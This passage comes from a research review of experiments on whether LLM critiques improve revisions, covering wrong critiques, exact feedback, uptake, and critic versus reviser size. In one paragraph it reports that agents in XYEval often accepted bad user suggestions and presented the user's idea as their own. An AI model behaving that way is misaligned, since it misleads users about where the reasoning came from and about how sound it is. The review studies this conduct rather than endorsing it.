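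However, under this formula, a revision that made an abstract much worse scores zero, the same as one that left its quality unchanged. We would need the average change in quality, including losses, to tell whether the mismatched critiques were useless or damaging.

Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation without a language model, which suggests that generic feedback might be enough on simple problems. A search program looked for the lowest point of a mathematical function, starting out stuck near a low point that wasn't the lowest, and received additional measurements of the function as feedback. On a simple two-dimensional function, one targeted measurement led it to the right region in every run, and so did 16 generic ones. On a harder six-dimensional function, 16 generic measurements never worked, while 16 targeted ones worked in 83% of runs.

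The comparison with revision is loose because a measurement is not a critique, but it fits a plausible general pattern. Almost any critique may lead to an improvement when an answer can be improved in many ways, but a generic one will usually miss the right correction when there is only one.

### Naming the part that needs correction

An incorrect translation into a formal language may need only a very small correction. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated ordinary sentences into signal temporal logic, a notation for stating how quantities must behave over time. For example, a sentence might require a temperature to stay below 80 degrees for the next ten seconds. If the model writes five seconds instead of ten, the whole formula is wrong, although only one number needs to change.

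The full feedback could point to the faulty part of the formula, such as a time interval or a missing condition. The control replaced this feedback with a cue to retry and kept the model and procedure the same.

All four models were more accurate with informative feedback. The gains ranged from 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points, with the largest for Qwen2.5-3B (26.5) and Qwen2.5-7B (26.0). Small models can therefore make good use of specific feedback, at least when it tells them which part of a short formula to change. The tiny code models' results may have differed because of the task as much as the models' size, since a model that is told a test failed still has to find the faulty line.

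The control was a single short instruction, so the informative condition also had more text. A placebo of the same length would have ruled out length as the explanation. But the 26-point gap is much larger than the gain from placebo bullets in the code experiment, which was three cases in 290, so extra words alone seem unlikely to have produced it.

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied a length-matched control to a longer process, in which a system repeatedly modifies an AI agent's prompts, tools and other supporting code. After each change, the system records the type of change and how much the agent's score rose or fell. Later versions can consult these records to reuse changes that worked and avoid those that failed.

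The researchers compared the real failure records with shuffled ones of the same length. They conclude that the benefit comes from matching each change with its actual result, not from the additional text. This supports the view that relevant content matters, although a shuffled record can also act as a false warning and lead the system to avoid a useful change.

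## What happens when the critique is wrong, and when it is exact?

Most of the experiments so far measured whether the answer improved, but not whether the reviser followed the critique. Either can happen without the other. A small content effect may therefore mean that the critiques were poor, or that the reviser made little use of good ones.

### Following a critique and benefiting from it

The `total` function, which returns 6 instead of 10 for n = 4, can illustrate all four combinations:

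| | The answer improves | The answer does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviser follows the critique** | Told to let the range run to n + 1, it does so and gets 10 | Told to start the total at 1, it does so and gets 7 |
| **The reviser does not follow it** | Told to start the total at 1, it ignores this and adds the missing n itself | Told to let the range run to n + 1, it returns the same program |

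Only the top left cell is evidence that the critique's content improved the answer, and even there the reviser might have found the fix by itself. In the top right cell, the content changed the program but did not help. An improvement in the bottom left cell must come from something other than the content, such as the second attempt. A failure in the bottom right cell is not evidence against the critique, because the reviser never used it.

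Deliberately wrong critiques can help distinguish these cases. If they make answers worse than no critique does, the reviser must be using what critiques say, even if its own critiques add little on average. If wrong and accurate critiques lead to the same gain, their content doesn't contribute to it. But that comparison needs some correct drafts, since only those can show whether a critique makes the reviser change a right answer to a wrong one.

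The effect of low uptake is easy to estimate if a critique that the reviser ignores has no effect at all. Then

content effect = u × (s − b)

where u is the share of revisions that follow an accurate critique, s is the success rate of those revisions, and b is the rate the same drafts would reach under the control condition. The worked example with 200 wrong drafts had a content effect of 5 percentage points. That could mean that the reviser always followed the critique and gained 5 points from it (u = 1, s − b = 5). It could also mean that the reviser followed one critique in ten and gained 50 points each time. A better critic would help in one case and a more responsive reviser in the other, but the scores alone look identical.

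### Wrong critiques

The cleanest experiment would have a model revise its own drafts, some right and some wrong, after reading either an accurate critique, a deliberately false one or neutral filler. A brief literature search found no experiment of exactly this kind in mathematics, code or question answering, though one may well exist. Chang and Geng came close when they told GPT-4 Turbo that correct answers were incorrect, but they did not give it a false reason.

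*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) has nearly the right design for this question, but it tests tools instead of critiques. An agent (a model that acts in steps and can call tools) received faithful evidence from a tool, misleading evidence from the same tool, or no evidence. Comparing misleading evidence with no evidence shows whether bad feedback does harm or merely fails to help. The main danger was misleading evidence that persisted and kept the agent from recovering. After a single misleading result, an agent could still get correct evidence from later calls. A critique-and-revise loop with the same weak critic in every round resembles the persistent case.

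Misleading advice from users also seems to do harm. In *XYEval* (2026), agents received a task and a bad suggestion for how to do it. Agents that followed the suggestion mostly failed, while those that disagreed with it mostly succeeded. The bad suggestions also more than doubled the number of first-person claims such as "I think", a sign that agents often presented the user's idea as their own. But the agents received this advice before they had written a draft, so the experiment tests how readily a model accepts a false claim, not how it revises. Following the suggestion also may not have caused the failures, since an agent that finds a task difficult may be more likely both to fail and to take bad advice.

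Models also write wrong critiques without being prompted to. In *MatSciBench*, most of the correct answers that became wrong during self-correction did so after a critique found fault with them, and self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.1% overall. It did less harm on harder questions, where the models had fewer correct answers to begin with. When it succeeded, it mostly caught errors in formulas (28.6%), calculations (25.1%) or concepts (24.2%). This suggests that revisers act on both correct and incorrect critiques. However, the same model wrote the critique and the revision, so a single misjudgement could have caused both the false critique and the wrong answer. To show that the critique itself caused the wrong answer, an experimenter would have to insert a false critique where the model had not written one.

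*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) varied the reviewer instead. The reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and a rejection led to a revision. On 100 problems, accuracy was 52% without review, 58% with self-review, 64% with a reviewer from another model family, and 52% with a weak reviewer.

The paper's p-values for these differences give a rough estimate of how many answers changed in each direction. If every condition began with the same answers, p = 0.146 for self-review fits 9 repairs and 3 false flips, and p = 0.0005 for the reviewer from another family fits 12 repairs and no false flips. The weak reviewer's net change of zero could mean that it changed nothing or that its repairs and false flips cancelled out.

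The paper concludes, as its title says, that a better reviewer is better at choosing what to reject, not at helping with the repair. If that is right, much of the benefit came from an accurate verdict on the draft, and less from the diagnosis. But one hundred problems are too few to rule out that the diagnosis also had a modest effect.

### Human critiques with injected errors

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, damaged accurate critiques in one respect at a time. The critiques came from their work collecting detailed descriptions of videos. A model drafted each description, a trained annotator wrote a critique, and a model revised the draft. The annotator kept correcting the critique until the revision was accurate.

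The researchers then had language models introduce three kinds of fault:

- Inaccurate critiques contained a false detail. For example, "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is wearing blue, not white".
- Incomplete critiques left out a necessary correction.
- Non-constructive critiques named the error but not the fix, such as "the man is not wearing white".

They trained the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on each set of critiques. The scores below therefore measure how well models performed after that training, not how well a model revised an answer with a damaged critique in its context.

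| Critiques used in training | Describing videos | Choosing the better description | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Human, without a second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Non-constructive | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
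| By Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

The first and last columns use BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-approved reference. Random guessing would score 50% in the middle column.

Every kind of damage to the critiques lowered every score, and false details did the most harm. Training on descriptions alone, without critiques or preference labels, gave a score of 12.0 for describing videos. Training with inaccurate critiques gave 12.1, so the inaccuracies removed nearly all the benefit of the extra training material. The amount of text can't easily explain this, because changing "black" to "blue" leaves a critique the same length.

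The three kinds of damage overlap, though. When a critique made only one point, the incomplete version replaced it with a false statement that the description was accurate and needed no edits. The same happened to some non-constructive critiques. Part of the harm that Cen and colleagues attribute to missing corrections and missing fixes may therefore come from false approval. The scores for writing critiques are also weak evidence of harm, because a model trained to imitate false critiques will write text that differs from the accurate references.

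A separate experiment in the paper tested revision. The model trained on the best critiques scored 17.1 with a single description. One round of direct revision lowered this to 15.9, and one round with a self-critique lowered it to 16.0 or 16.4, depending on the procedure. After 16 rounds, direct revision reached 17.5 and the two critique procedures reached 18.4 and 18.0, while generating 16 fresh descriptions and selecting the best with a trained scorer reached 25.1. Accurate critiques were valuable as training material, but the trained model's own critiques added at most 0.9 points to direct revision.

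### Feedback based on the true answer

At the other extreme, *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models improve with nearly ideal feedback. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, the full solution if one was available, and all the earlier attempts. It then explained which step was wrong and how to proceed, without revealing the answer, and a filter removed the answer if it appeared anyway. The model being tested had up to ten rounds to get the question right.

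The content of the feedback clearly mattered. The researchers compared it with a bare message that the answer was wrong, also for up to ten rounds. The table shows the advantage of the detailed feedback in percentage points:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 | +10.6 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so these gains amount to 8, 10 and 8 problems. As in Renze and Guven's experiment, the critic had access to the answer, so the gains are an upper estimate of what a self-critique could contribute.

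The models still fell short of what the feedback should have allowed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues estimated a ceiling, the accuracy an ideal model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. Even the best models ended 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The models did worst at multiplying five-digit numbers under hexadecimal rules, an unfamiliar form of arithmetic, where none exceeded 20% after ten rounds. Two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication.

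The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved by cause of failure. On two sets of knowledge questions, o4-mini attributed 63–72% of the failures to Claude not incorporating clear and accurate feedback, and 25–31% to poor feedback. On GPQA and AIME, it attributed 86–100% to Claude not incorporating the feedback, though the AIME percentages are based on very few problems. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

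Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but poor uptake in these results reflects a lack of ability as well as a failure to respond. A model can accept a correction and then fail to carry it out. If it is told that the third step of a long multiplication is wrong, for example, it may redo that step and make another mistake.

They tested several explanations for the shortfall:

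- Overconfidence: the average probability that a model gave to the words of its first answer did not predict how much it improved.
- Familiarity: models did not respond consistently better or worse to feedback about well-known people and things, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- Complexity: the number of reasoning steps that a problem required had little relation to the shortfall.
- Difficult questions: different models got stuck on different questions, so a few stubborn questions were not to blame.

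These tests rule out simple versions of each explanation. A model could still be overconfident in a way that word probabilities don't capture.

Part of the shortfall comes from models repeating wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, they often stayed with one or two options even after repeated, accurate feedback that these were wrong. Making the models' word choices more random in each round helped little. When the researchers had a model write 25 answers per round and submitted one it had not tried before, accuracy rose further but remained below the ceiling.

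The models in this study are old. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 the exact checklist items it had missed, it reached 98.4%, so a model can act on nearly all of the feedback when the feedback states what to add.

### Exact corrections of length and wording

A critique of a mathematical proof can be vague or mistaken even when the critic knows the answer. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by choosing requirements that a simple program can check completely. One set of tasks required a text to have an exact number of words and keep certain phrases. Another required particular words in particular places, and a third combined sentence counts with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. If a draft had 112 words and the target was 100, the feedback gave both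 numbers and an instruction to delete 12 words.

Nineteen models had up to eight revisions on each of 480 tasks per set. The table shows the share of tasks on which selected models met every requirement:

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
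| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Mean of all 19 models | 42.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% |

The strongest models used exact feedback almost perfectly, while others failed most of the time. Model size was a poor predictor of success, since Llama 3.1 8B far outperformed Qwen3 32B on exact length.

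These scores also depend on the quality of the first drafts, so the researchers had different models revise the same drafts on 240 of the exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded on 76.2% of the tasks, Gemma 2 9B on 33.8%, Qwen3 14B on 17.1% and GLM-4 9B on 12.9%. Llama did even better with the other models' drafts than with its own. The tasks and the rules for feedback were also the same, so the difference must come mainly from how the models revised.

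Exact length also allows a direct measurement of uptake. If the error is the current length minus the target, then

new error = old error + change in length

The 112-word draft is 12 words over its 100-word target. Deleting 12 words fixes it, deleting 5 leaves it 7 over, and deleting 30 leaves it 18 under, which is further from the target than before. Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same texts with different targets and recorded the length of a single revision. Each model had its own pattern, which reappeared on new texts. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too much and add too little. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has nearly as many parameters, the median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20, so size alone does not make a model responsive to feedback.

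Failed runs often returned to an earlier version of the text word for word, and runs that did this were much less likely to recover. Removing the earlier dialogue while keeping the current draft and feedback changed how often models escaped this repetition. It did not reliably raise their final success, so seeing old attempts does not fully explain the failures.

The experiment has no condition with vague feedback or filler, so it measures how well models use exact feedback, but not how much its content adds. Counting words is also an unusual skill, and a model that can't reliably count to 100 may still follow advice about an argument or a program.

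### Larger critics and larger revisers

If uptake limits the value of critiques, a better critic should help less than a better reviser. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on 1,000 writing tasks with models from the Qwen and Llama families. In some comparisons, they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the draft and reviser the same. In others, they kept the draft and critique and replaced the reviser. A language model scored the quality of each critique and how far the revision followed it. The table shows the changes on a ten-point scale:

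| Change | Critique quality | Uptake | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser, same critique (4 comparisons) | – | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote better critiques, but revisers did not follow those critiques more closely, and the texts improved only a little more. In one example, a story about martial arts and calligraphy, Qwen3-8B as critic asked for specific additions, such as a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. Qwen3-32B asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. Its critique scored higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but the revision followed it far less closely (3.50 against 8.75). Kim and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how common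 the problem is.

The gain of 0.15 from using a larger critic is bigger than it looks, because it equals 1.5 points on the 100-point scale that the researchers use elsewhere. On that scale, direct revision by Qwen3-8B gained only 0.97 points.

The benefit of a larger reviser is also harder to interpret. A larger model would probably improve the text more even without a critique, and these comparisons have no direct-revision control. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes one. When researchers had introduced faults into the answers, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large one. On natural examples, the shares rose from 26% to 53% and from 70% to 89%. The large model did better in every condition, but the small one gained more from the feedback. The score measures whether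 the revision resolved the issue named in the feedback, which favors a reviser that has read it.

Kim and colleagues provide a better test of content in another experiment. They trained a critic from the same Qwen3-8B model that served as reviser. The training rewarded critiques that identified a real weakness, that the reviser followed, and that improved the aspect they addressed. Qwen3-8B then revised the same drafts with different critiques in view:

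| Critique | Gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | +0.97 |
| Generic | +1.01 |
| From the trained critic, for a different text | +0.55 |
| From gpt-oss-120B, untrained for this task | +1.49 |
| From the trained critic, for this text | +2.78 |

The matched critique beat the generic one by 1.77 points, so content accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain. The shuffled critiques had the same style and length, so extra text probably doesn't explain the difference. Critiques from the much larger but untrained critic beat a generic critique by only 0.48 points. An experiment with only that critic would have shown a small content effect, although the same reviser could gain over three times as much from critiques suited to it.

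Rewarding the critic only for the quality of its critiques (+1.90) or only for better revisions (+2.11) gave smaller gains. This supports the distinction between a critique that looks good and one the reviser can use. The result comes from one reviser and an automatic evaluator. Human readers preferred the method's final models, but they did not compare these revisions.

### Revisions that do not address the feedback

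*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 16 models used feedback over up to five attempts at tasks in coding, instruction following, medicine and other areas. The simplest failure is to submit the same answer again. On two coding benchmarks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous program, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. A model that returns its draft unchanged in nearly half of all cases can get at most about half of a critique's possible benefit.

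Other revisions change the answer without fixing the error that the feedback identified. In one task, GPT-5.2 was told to act as an adviser on side jobs and to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each later attempt, the model again answered that painting still matters and changed only the side job it recommended. It failed all five attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash passed on its fourth with the same kind of feedback.

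To see how common this is, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions from four benchmarks. It judged that 22% satisfied none of the feedback, 34% some of it and 44% all of it. Revisions that satisfied none almost never passed. Many that satisfied all of it also failed, because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened mostly on tasks with many separate requirements. Such a revision has perfect uptake but no measured benefit, even though the critique was correct.

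Poor uptake was not always the problem, however. In a set of tasks that require specialised knowledge, the researchers measured how many of the requirements failed at first a model could meet in its best later attempt. The results combine five models with 30 tasks each:

| What the model receives | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| The task alone (blind resampling) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and a notice of failure | 34.4% |
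| Earlier answers and a critique by a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Earlier answers and a critique by a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Revising with a critique written without the grading criteria did no better than starting again. When the critic knew the criteria, the same models fixed twice as many unmet requirements, so they could use relevant feedback. The critiques written without the criteria failed because they did not identify what the grader was looking for. Some of the advantage of a critic that knows the criteria comes from revealing them to the model, which would not normally know them when critiquing its own work.
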